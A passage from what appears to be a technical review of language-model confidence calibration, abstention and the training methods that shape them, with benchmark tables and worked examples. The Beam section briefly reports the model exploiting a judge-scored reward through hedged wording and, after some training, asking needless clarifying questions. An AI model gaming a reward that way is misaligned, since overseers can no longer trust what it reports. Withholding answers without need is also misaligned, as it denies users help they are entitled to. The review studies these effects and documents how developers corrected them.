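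That is doubtful when some of the candidates are language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) points out that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and that models can struggle with tasks people find mundane. Knowing that few doctors can answer a question may therefore tell us little about how a model will do on it.

Researchers can instead use the model's own success rate, for example by asking it each question 15 times. This measures what is hard for that model, but it can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone calls the 20 questions it got wrong "hard" and the other 80 "easy", the model will look very overconfident on the hard questions, where its accuracy is 0%, and underconfident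 on the easy ones, where its accuracy is 100%, purely because of how the questions were sorted. To avoid this, researchers have to decide which questions are hard without looking at the answers they will score.

### The hard-easy effect in people

People are most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found the effect in an experiment with three levels of difficulty. Participants underestimated their chances at the easiest level, where 87% succeeded, and overestimated them at the two harder levels, even after they had passed the first level and chosen to go on.

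Part of the effect may be statistical. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of being right on easy questions and a 50% chance on hard ones, but can only partly tell them apart. They might state 80% confidence on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, their confidence and accuracy both average 70%, so they are not overconfident overall. But they are underconfident by ten points on the easy questions and overconfident by ten points on the hard ones. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements is enough to produce this pattern.

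Peter Juslin and colleagues added in 2000 that overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so sorting questions by accuracy builds a relationship between overconfidence and difficulty into the calculation. They also noted that people choosing between two answers can't state less than 50% confidence, so on very hard questions random error can only raise their stated confidence.

Which of these explanations is right matters to anyone setting a threshold. Overconfidence that comes from sorting questions by the answers people gave will disappear on a fresh set of questions, but if confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, the overconfidence will return whenever the questions get harder.

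### The same effect in models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on LSAT logic puzzles, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, where their accuracy was higher.

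These results could partly reflect the sorting problem, so the researchers also built a test called LifeEval, whose difficulty they control. They give a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. A question's difficulty is one minus the highest probability any guess could have, so it doesn't depend on the models' answers.

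On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence when their true chance was 92.0%. The table shows six of the models, with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty in the last column. A model with a slope of 0 is equally overconfident at every level of difficulty, while the confidence of a model with a slope of about 1 hardly changes with difficulty.

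| | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The six models are almost equally accurate, but Claude 3 Haiku's expected calibration error (ECE) is more than ten times Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o is the most accurate, but its confidence changes much less with difficulty than DeepSeek-R1's. The average slope was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Newer models that reason before answering may therefore have much less of a problem, at least on this kind of question.

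LifeEval also makes the difficulty easy to see. Anyone can tell that guessing an age at death to within a year is harder than guessing it to within 20 years. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions that nobody could know the answer to, and its models mostly recognised that they were guessing. They tended to state 25% confidence, even where they were right far more often than that. Obvious difficulty can thus make models underconfident. (The most accurate of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That was Claude Opus 4.6.)

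An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), looked at whether models decline hard questions, not only at how confident they are. Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Questions that people expected to be hard were generally harder for the models too, but the models made errors even on the easiest questions. The early models often avoided answering, while the larger, further-trained ones avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often.

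This does not hold for every later model. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstains often on SimpleQA. The 2024 results are better read as evidence that more capable models can abstain less, not that they always do.

### Questions that look easy

A threshold is most likely to fail on questions that are hard but look familiar. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions in the style of the USMLE for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. One describes a patient with no brain who is taking a blood thinner, which in most exam questions would point to bleeding in the brain. Others are likely to lead the model to treat the patient when it should first ask for more information, and 53 of the 100 questions include asking for more information as an answer option.

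The questions need little specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical graduate. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models scored between 48% and 52%. The models were from around the end of 2024, so current ones may do better.

To measure confidence, the researchers gave each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and recorded how often its answers agreed. They did the same with 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro. Brier scores were much worse on the new questions than on those from MMLU-Pro, and the leading models were overconfident despite their low accuracy. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

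Brier scores worsened partly because accuracy fell. A model that gave the same answer all 15 times to every question would have a Brier score of 0.2 at 80% accuracy and 0.5 at 50%. But the score would have worsened by less if the model's answers had varied more on the new, harder questions.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of its 15 attempts on nine of them, and in at most four attempts on another eight. They call these eight "confidently incorrect", but they base that label only on how often the model was right. If its wrong answers were spread over several options, agreement among its attempts would be low and a threshold could still flag them.

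Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet these exact questions, so their study shows how confidence can fail but not how often it would fail in a clinic. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar failure on a graduate economics exam, which models took with and without a red herring added to the problems. The red herring did the most damage on problems that the models had rated as easy. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a red herring can't lower accuracy on a problem that a model never solves. Even so, a system that sends a person only the problems that seem difficult would miss many of these errors.

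Models from 2026 still make many of their errors at high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six developers, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. When the evidence needed to answer was buried, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence (72%) were given at 80% confidence or more. That share falls to about 50% under a provisional rescoring in which fewer answers count as wrong.

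### Humanity's Last Exam

The calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam reports resembles ECE but squares the gaps, as the formula in *TCSAlgBench* (2026) shows:

calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/n) · (aₖ − cₖ)² )

The symbols mean the same as in the ECE formula. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never lower than ECE computed with the same groups.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the models scored below 10% at launch and had calibration errors above 80%. These results are partly due to how the organisers chose the questions. They only considered a question if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. Choosing questions this way is like picking out the 20 errors of the calibrated model above, so it exaggerates the overconfidence of the models the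 organisers used. Results from models that did not yet exist are better evidence because the questions could not be selected against them, although these newer models may share some of the older ones' mistakes.

Calibration error has fallen since then. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. However, Kalai and colleagues noted that most of the models still had errors above 70% in September 2025. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate model (54.8%) has a calibration error of 39%, and the second most accurate (46.5%) has an error of 20%.

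Most of the improvement in calibration error seems to come from higher accuracy. The ten least accurate models on the leaderboard average 5% accuracy and a calibration error of 83%. Among the ten most accurate, the nine with a published calibration error average 43% accuracy and an error of 44%. Accuracy is 38 points higher and calibration error is 39 points lower, which is about what would happen if both groups stated nearly 90% confidence. Models with similar accuracy can still have very different calibration errors. One model has 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34%, while another has 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72%.

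Faulty questions also raise the calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) had experts recheck the exam. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. The table's last column shows the error each model would have on the corrected exam if it always claimed 100% confidence.

| | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected | Calibration error if always certain |
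|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56% | 48.2% | 49% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40% | 46.8% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45% | 43.3% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55% | 38.8% | 46% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 66% | 38.2% | 57% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56% | 36.4% | 46% | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73% | 29.0% | 63% | 71% |

The corrections lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points, about as much as they raised its accuracy. Some confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct. The corrections may slightly favour the models, because the experts used models' answers as supporting evidence. On the corrected exam, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but its calibration error was still only a little lower than if it had always claimed certainty. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate and had a much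 lower calibration error.

The models were a little less confident on faulty questions. After the experts repaired the wording of these questions, average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

These results show that an answer given with 90% confidence is usually much less likely to be right on Humanity's Last Exam than on a medical licensing exam. But calibration error on the exam doesn't measure how often a model misleads people. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would get the worst possible score. The exam also doesn't test whether a model would decline the questions it can't answer.

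### Moving a threshold to harder questions

Suppose a hospital tests a model on an exam with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and lets it answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. The model answers 75 of the easy questions, 97% of them correctly, and 10 of the hard ones, 60% of them correctly. The hospital then uses the model with the same threshold, but now 80 of every 100 questions are hard.

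| | On the exam | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered | 75 of 80 | about 19 of 20 |
| Hard questions answered | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Wrong answers | about 6 | about 17 |
| Coverage | 85% | 59% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 28% |

The model still answers the same share of each kind of question, with the same accuracy on each. On the exam, about 93% of its answers above the threshold were right, so the threshold of 0.9 looked sound. It already did badly on the hard questions, but the exam had too few of them to affect the total much. The hospital might even take the drop in coverage as a sign that the system is abstaining when it should.

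Terven and colleagues used 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA to calibrate Qwen3-14B's own judgement of whether its answers were true, then applied the same calibration to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than about 35% of the answers should be wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40.2% and got 23.0% of those answers wrong. On NQ-Open, it answered 21.2% and got 63.2% of them wrong.

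The system's confidence reflected some of the added difficulty, since it answered only half as often, but it still abstained far too rarely. In the hospital example, only the mix of questions changed, whereas here confidence also became less informative. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 on TriviaQA to 0.65 on NQ-Open, so the wrong answers were harder to pick out at any threshold.

The 63.2% is probably too high, because Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer. They reviewed 75 NQ-Open responses and found 19 correct answers that this rule had marked wrong. They also trained a separate selector to judge the answers, and its NQ-Open score rose after these corrections. The corrected score was still slightly below that of a system that never answers, but the remaining uncertainty is large enough that the selector could actually be better.

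Confidence can also help distinguish the problems a model will solve from those it won't, even when its average is far from the model's actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the nine conjectures it rated at 80% or higher, and three of the 61 it rated below 70%.

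Such estimates would help a mathematician choose which problems to give the model first, but no reported threshold picked out a group of problems on which most attempts succeeded. The ranking is also less certain than 87 problems would suggest, because some of the nine were closely linked, with one argument solving two of them and another solving three.

### What a guarantee promises

Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier came with a guarantee on selective risk. A guarantee of this kind might state, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the answers above a threshold are wrong. To get one, a tester fixes the threshold, checks m answers above it, and counts the errors. If the true error rate is r, the probability of finding no errors is

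(1 − r)^m

With m = 300 and r = 1%, this is about 5%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, finding no errors would be even less likely. A tester who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. With no errors in m answers, the limit is roughly 3/m. The table also shows the limits when 1% of the checked answers are wrong.

| Answers checked | Upper limit, no errors found | Upper limit, 1% found wrong |
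|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

A perfect score on a 100-question exam is compatible with an error rate of 3%, even on questions of exactly the same kind. Only the questions a system answers count towards the sample, so if it answers 30% of them, the tester needs about 1,000 questions to get 300 answers. The tester must also choose the threshold before looking at the results, or correct for choosing it afterwards. If the tester tries ten thresholds and divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among them, finding no errors in 300 answers only supports an upper limit of about 1.8% on the error rate.

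All of this assumes that each new answer has the same chance of being wrong as the ones the tester checked. The hospital could check thousands of answers to exam questions with the 80–20 mix and measure the 7% error rate very precisely, but that would not help it predict the 28% error rate it gets in use.

Conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to build sets of plausible options, has the same limitation. Its cutoff is set so that the 10% of old questions on which the model did worst fall beyond it. A new question from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has about a 10% chance of falling beyond the cutoff. This requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. When the new questions are harder, more than 10% of them fall beyond the cutoff.

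Even when its assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. A method that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones.

Conformal methods can also decide when to abstain, but Terven and colleagues warn that they control the probability that a question receives a wrong answer, not selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions answered. If a system answers 10 of 100 questions and gets five wrong, only 5% of the questions have received a wrong answer, but half of the answers are wrong, and that is the rate that matters to a patient who has received one.

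If the hospital had known that only the mix of easy and hard questions would change, it could have predicted the 28% by reweighting the exam's error rates for each kind. But it would have needed more hard questions to predict this reliably. The model answered only ten hard questions on the exam and got four wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

### What local recalibration can repair

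The alternative is to collect questions from the setting where the model will be used, mark its answers, and adjust its confidence to match how often it is right. The simplest adjustments need little data because they fit only one or two numbers. Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold from just 20 marked questions, and abstaining below it substantially improved scores when each wrong answer lost one or two points. Twenty questions are too few for a strong guarantee, however, because even with no errors in 20 answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 14%.

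Recalibration can correct the level of confidence. In Terven and colleagues' study, calibrating on TriviaQA lowered the Brier score on new TriviaQA questions from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the adjustment didn't change the answers' ranking by confidence.

This makes discrimination more important than calibration in a model that will be recalibrated. Across the 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested, average accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but only weakly with calibration error (−0.21, not statistically significant). A high exam score was therefore some evidence of good discrimination, which recalibration can't supply. These were older models, and accuracy and AUROC were measured on the same questions, so the correlation may not hold when a model moves to harder ones.

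In the hospital example, grading the local answers would show that those with confidence above 0.9 are right only 72% of the time. Suppose a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, so answering breaks even at 75% accuracy. Keeping the old threshold would then lose 7.5 points per 100 questions, which is worse than withholding every answer. Giving only the easy answers would gain 16.5 points. If confidence is equally high on easy and hard questions, no adjustment to it can separate them.

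The hospital would need something else that distinguishes them, such as the medical specialty or how common the condition is. It could also train a separate model to judge the answers, as Terven and colleagues did. Their selector took both the question and the answer as input, and it raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.65 to 0.79 without training on that dataset. At the threshold of 0.65, however, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong.

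Recalibrating on an easy exam may not help. On the Spanish residency exam, for example, even the least confident answers were right often enough to be worth giving under the scoring rule, so the results can't show at what confidence a model should abstain. Recalibrating on local data solves this only if the data include enough of the hard questions, and the solution lasts only until the questions or the model change.

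## How training changes accuracy and abstention separately

A developer can change how often a model abstains with little effect on how many questions it gets right. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained several versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition mathematics problems, varying the penalty for wrong answers. The version with no penalty got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong. The version that lost a point for each error got 87.6% right, got 6.3% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 6.1%. A test that reports only accuracy would rate the two about equally, although the penalized version made just over half as many errors.

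Developers train a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. Accuracy and abstention can therefore move together, separately or in opposite directions.

### Next-word training

In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain word follows 70% of the passages that look alike to the model. If the model gives that word a probability of q and everything else 1 − q, its average penalty is

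−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If a token follows a given context 70% of the time in the training text, the expected pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. These probabilities also roughly match the chance that an answer is right when the text usually answers that kind of question correctly, but not when it repeats a misconception.

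Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues point out that this work covered a single series of models, and that the one fine-tuned model it briefly examined was quite miscalibrated. Even a calibrated pretrained model doesn't abstain by itself. It continues the text it is given, so someone has to apply a threshold to its probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer.

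### Training on preferences

Developers then train the model towards responses that people prefer. This training rewards the model for picking the better response, whether or not its probabilities match any frequency. Suppose the model thinks option B is right with probability 60% and option C with probability 40%. If it chooses B with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

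The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so rewarding correct answers pushes the token probability of B towards 100%, although B is still right only 60% of the time. Accuracy need not change, because B was already the model's most probable answer.

GPT-4 fits this account. Post-training barely changed its average exam score but clearly worsened its calibration on part of MMLU, according to OpenAI's technical report.

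Post-training stops well short of pushing the probability of every answer to 100%, so token probabilities can still carry information about errors. Plaut and colleagues found that most chat models gave probabilities that were too high but still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the models' information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. However, they tested only chat versions, so their claim about the effect of fine-tuning relies on a comparison with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier models.

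After post-training, models with the same score can differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a smaller open model, SOLAR 10.7B, both averaged about 67% accuracy across Plaut and colleagues' five sets of questions, but their AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.60. The two models differ in much besides post-training, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause. Further training in a subject doesn't necessarily help either. MedGemma's extra medical training lowered its confidence without making it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

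Preference training also affects how readily a model abstains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training for Beam, a large open model from the company Reflection. Some training tasks required Beam to ask a simulated customer follow-up questions, and it then began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. Reflection responded by penalizing answers that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering or by refusing without good reason. A penalty like this could easily discourage justified abstention too.

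Post-training can also encourage abstention. Reflection removed example responses in which a model guessed at facts that needed live data instead of expressing uncertainty. Its human raters also judged whether each response expressed uncertainty appropriately.

### Rewarding only right answers

Many developers then use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, the program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention gets the same score as a wrong answer, as it does on most exams.

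An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* helps to show what this does to abstention. Let s be the share of the model's responses that abstain, and let g be how much better abstaining scores than answering, in standard deviations. The log-odds of abstaining then change at a rate proportional to

g · s(1 − s)

With the usual reward, abstaining earns 0 and answering earns more than 0 on average whenever the model has some chance of being right. So g is negative, and abstention becomes rarer. If the model has no chance at all, g is zero and the training leaves its habits alone. The training therefore removes abstentions on questions where guessing sometimes works. (The equation simplifies a lot, but a version of it predicted the gains in reward across 318 of Reflection's training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.)

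Before their main study, Terven and colleagues compared a reward for right answers only with one that penalizes errors. They trained Qwen3-14B with each reward and tested both versions on new TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. On a scale where abstaining on every question scores zero, the version trained with a penalty scored 3.4 points per 100 questions, and the version trained only for right answers scored −13.3.

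*Honesty over Accuracy* also attributes the behavior of 11 leading models to this kind of training. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when the prompt stated a large penalty for errors. Much of their training is secret, so these results are weak evidence about the cause. The researchers had more control over Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained briefly on medical questions with a reward for right answers only. It abstained on 6.6% of MedMCQA questions when told that errors lost one point and on 5.9% when told that they lost five. But it may have ignored penalties before that training too.

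### Reasoning and confidence in long answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured how reasoning affects confidence in long answers. They generated tasks such as multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences and predicting a program's output. Each task has only one right answer, so software can mark every part of a response without a judge.

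One study compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, with only one model in each pair trained to reason. It also tested the ordinary models with prompts to reason step by step. Overall, reasoning improved the share of parts that were right by 78.2% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 60.8%, but it worsened AUROC, which measures ranking, by 23.3%. These changes are relative, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.61. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had small effects, while training models to reason produced larger gains in accuracy and larger losses in ranking.

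The better calibration came from the higher accuracy. Once Amit and colleagues accounted for accuracy, reasoning had no significant effect on expected calibration error (ECE) (p = 0.567). They conclude that reasoning makes models more accurate but less able to distinguish their errors from their correct answers.

One possible reason is that their confidence measures cover only the final answer, while any doubt would appear in the reasoning. Once a model has worked out a number in its reasoning, it will copy that number into the answer with a probability near 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

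AUROC can also fall without leaving users worse off. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. It has low confidence in 30 of the errors, but its confidence in the other ten is the same as in its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.875. If reasoning turns the 30 low-confidence errors into confident right answers, only the other ten errors remain and AUROC falls to 0.5. Before the change, a confidence threshold could at best reduce the error rate to 14%, with ten wrong out of 70 answers. Now the model gives all 100 answers with 10% wrong. AUROC alone can't distinguish this improvement from a real loss of information about errors.

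The result may not carry over to exams. Amit and colleagues found that the confidence measures that worked best on their tasks were often not the best on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models' stated confidence also followed difficulty better than other models' did on the life-expectancy questions described earlier. I consider the loss of ranking well supported for token probabilities in long, structured answers, but an open question for stated confidence on exam questions.

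### Rewarding abstention

The simplest remedy is to make abstaining worth something during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* calls its method Reinforced Hesitation, and gives each response a reward of

1 if it is right
0 if it abstains
−L if it is wrong

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as on an exam with a penalty of L for wrong answers. The model only has to learn which kinds of question to answer and which to abstain on, and never has to state its confidence.

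The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty, using 25,600 questions from MedMCQA. They then tested each version on 1,273 questions from MedQA, which they had not used for training. The shares of right answers in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Penalty in training | Break-even | Answered | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Right, share of answers |
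|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 75.6% | 42.8% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

Each penalized version, when it answered, was right often enough to beat its own break-even accuracy. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.5% of the questions, which is sensible because the break-even accuracy was 91% and no version reached it.

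The version trained with a penalty of 1 tended to abstain on questions that the version trained without a penalty was less likely to get right. It abstained on 292 questions in at least half of its 16 attempts at each. The unpenalized version was right on 36.0% of these, compared with 52.5% overall. If the abstentions had been random, the two figures would have been about the same.

This is clear evidence of selective abstention, but the selection is far from precise. The unpenalized version must have been right on about 57% of the questions outside the 292. Withholding its answers to those 292 would remove 31% of its errors, but also 16% of its right answers. Abstention was much more selective on the mathematics problems, where the unpenalized model was right on 33.6% of the problems that the version with a penalty of 1 declined, against 88.5% overall.

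A model can't learn to abstain this way if it never abstains during training. Terven and colleagues point out that when every sampled response to a question is an answer, their error penalty lowers all the rewards equally. Training compares the responses with each other, so the penalty cancels out. The Beam report's equation implies the same, since s(1 − s) is close to zero when almost no responses abstain.

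### The Beam results

Reflection dealt with this by first training Beam on a set of examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions and the rest correct answers. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam, so the abstentions were on questions that a similar model had failed to answer correctly. For the reinforcement learning, Reflection picked questions on which the model's responses earned different rewards, because the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always declines.

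The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as when a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention scores 0. Only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks used this reward.

An earlier five-level reward distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but Beam learned to exploit it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording. Reflection then instructed the judge to count hedged answers as abstentions, partly so that the model would not learn to refuse in other tasks where a tentative answer is useful.

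Beam's confident errors became rarer during training, while its accuracy on questions whose answers it already knew stayed about the same. Reflection says that the training taught Beam no new facts and reduced its wrong answers without increasing its right ones. Scores on an exam that gives no credit for abstaining would therefore barely change.

Beam also has a setting for reasoning effort. Reflection found that the model gave more wrong answers at high effort, and AbstentionBench had found the same for reasoning models on unanswerable questions. Before the reinforcement learning, Beam gave a wrong answer at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

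These percentages cover only the questions that Beam declined at low effort, not the whole test, and that group probably grew as the model learned to abstain. If Beam declined 20 questions before training and 60 afterwards, 41% would be about eight errors and 12% about seven. The fall shows that abstentions became more stable when the model reasoned for longer, but it doesn't measure how many errors this prevented. The percentages also don't count the declined questions that Beam answered correctly at high effort, where abstaining had lost a right answer.

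Beam compares less favorably with other open models. On the public questions of the original AA-Omniscience, its net score was 10.8, compared with 22.6 for GLM 5.3 and 6.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although those two models both got 44.5% on SimpleQA Verified. Beam got 41.8% on SimpleQA Verified, so it had a higher net score than DeepSeek despite slightly lower accuracy on that test. Abstention training is meant to produce this pattern, but net scores also depend on how many AA-Omniscience questions each model can answer.

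### Training the model or filtering its answers

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and have something else decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They used four variants of reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain at a stated threshold, and also tested the calibrated filter and the trained selector from the previous section. The table gives results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, combined over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

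| | Answered | Wrong, share of answers | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0% | – | 0 |

At the lower threshold, the selector and the filter both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At the higher threshold, the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% with an error rate of 11.3%. Refitting the filter with the selector's training data made no difference, so the selector's advantage came from learning to recognise bad answers rather than from having more data to set the confidence level.

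Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain, since every variant scored far better than the original model. But the variants' ranking changed between training runs, and no variant beat the filter on average.

*Honesty over Accuracy* found the opposite on mathematics. It compared Reinforced Hesitation with a method that trained a model to state calibrated confidence and used software to abstain when that confidence fell below a threshold. At a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, both methods got just under 3% of the problems wrong, but Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9% right and the other method got 42.7%. With no penalty, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

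The two studies may disagree because of how much training the models had. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for each reinforcement learning run, while their selector learned from 2,000. Their selector is also a stronger baseline than a threshold on stated confidence. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which approach is better when both get ample training. The selector was much faster, with its three runs taking 1.9 hours and the 12 reinforcement learning runs taking 23.7.

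A filter makes the threshold easier to change afterwards. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes an attempt to train a single model for all penalties by stating the penalty in the prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only eight percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. In Terven and colleagues' study, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by two points. It did so even in a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so the small effect can't be attributed to the model learning the different penalties.

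A hospital that uses another organization's model usually can't retrain it, but it could train a selector. The selector in this study needs graded examples of the model's answers and an extra step after each response, but it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

### The costs of learned abstention

The most obvious drawback is lost coverage. At a penalty of 5, the medical model answered about one question in 18, and a doctor would soon stop asking it. With the same penalty, the mathematics model still got 81.8% of its problems right and 5.2% wrong. It started from much higher accuracy, so many more of its answers were above the break-even point. A model that knows more can therefore reach a given error rate while abstaining less often.

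Some of the answers lost to abstention would have been right. *Honesty over Accuracy* also trained a model on logic puzzles and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, asking again raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four-fifths of the abstentions became right answers, well above the 50% at which answering and abstaining earn the same expected reward. The model had often given up too early, and in 59% of the 44 abstentions examined, its stated reason was time or effort. The reward is partly responsible because it scores abstentions the same on easy and hopeless puzzles.

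Passing declined questions to a less cautious model gets more of them answered but also increases errors. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models, ordered from the most cautious to the unpenalized one, got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. The unpenalized model alone got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong. Removing that model from the chain cut errors to 6.9% and left 4.6% of the problems unanswered, close to the results of the model with a penalty of 1 alone.

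It is also unclear how far learned abstention carries over to other questions. MedMCQA questions are short, with a median of 11 words, while MedQA questions are patient histories with a median of 114. The version with a penalty of 1 answered 53.8% of MedMCQA questions and 75.6% of MedQA questions, although the unpenalized version was about equally accurate on both. The share of all questions that the penalized version got wrong rose from 21.9% on MedMCQA to 32.8% on MedQA. Longer questions apparently made it more likely to answer without making it much more likely to be right. Abstention carried over better in the versions with higher penalties.

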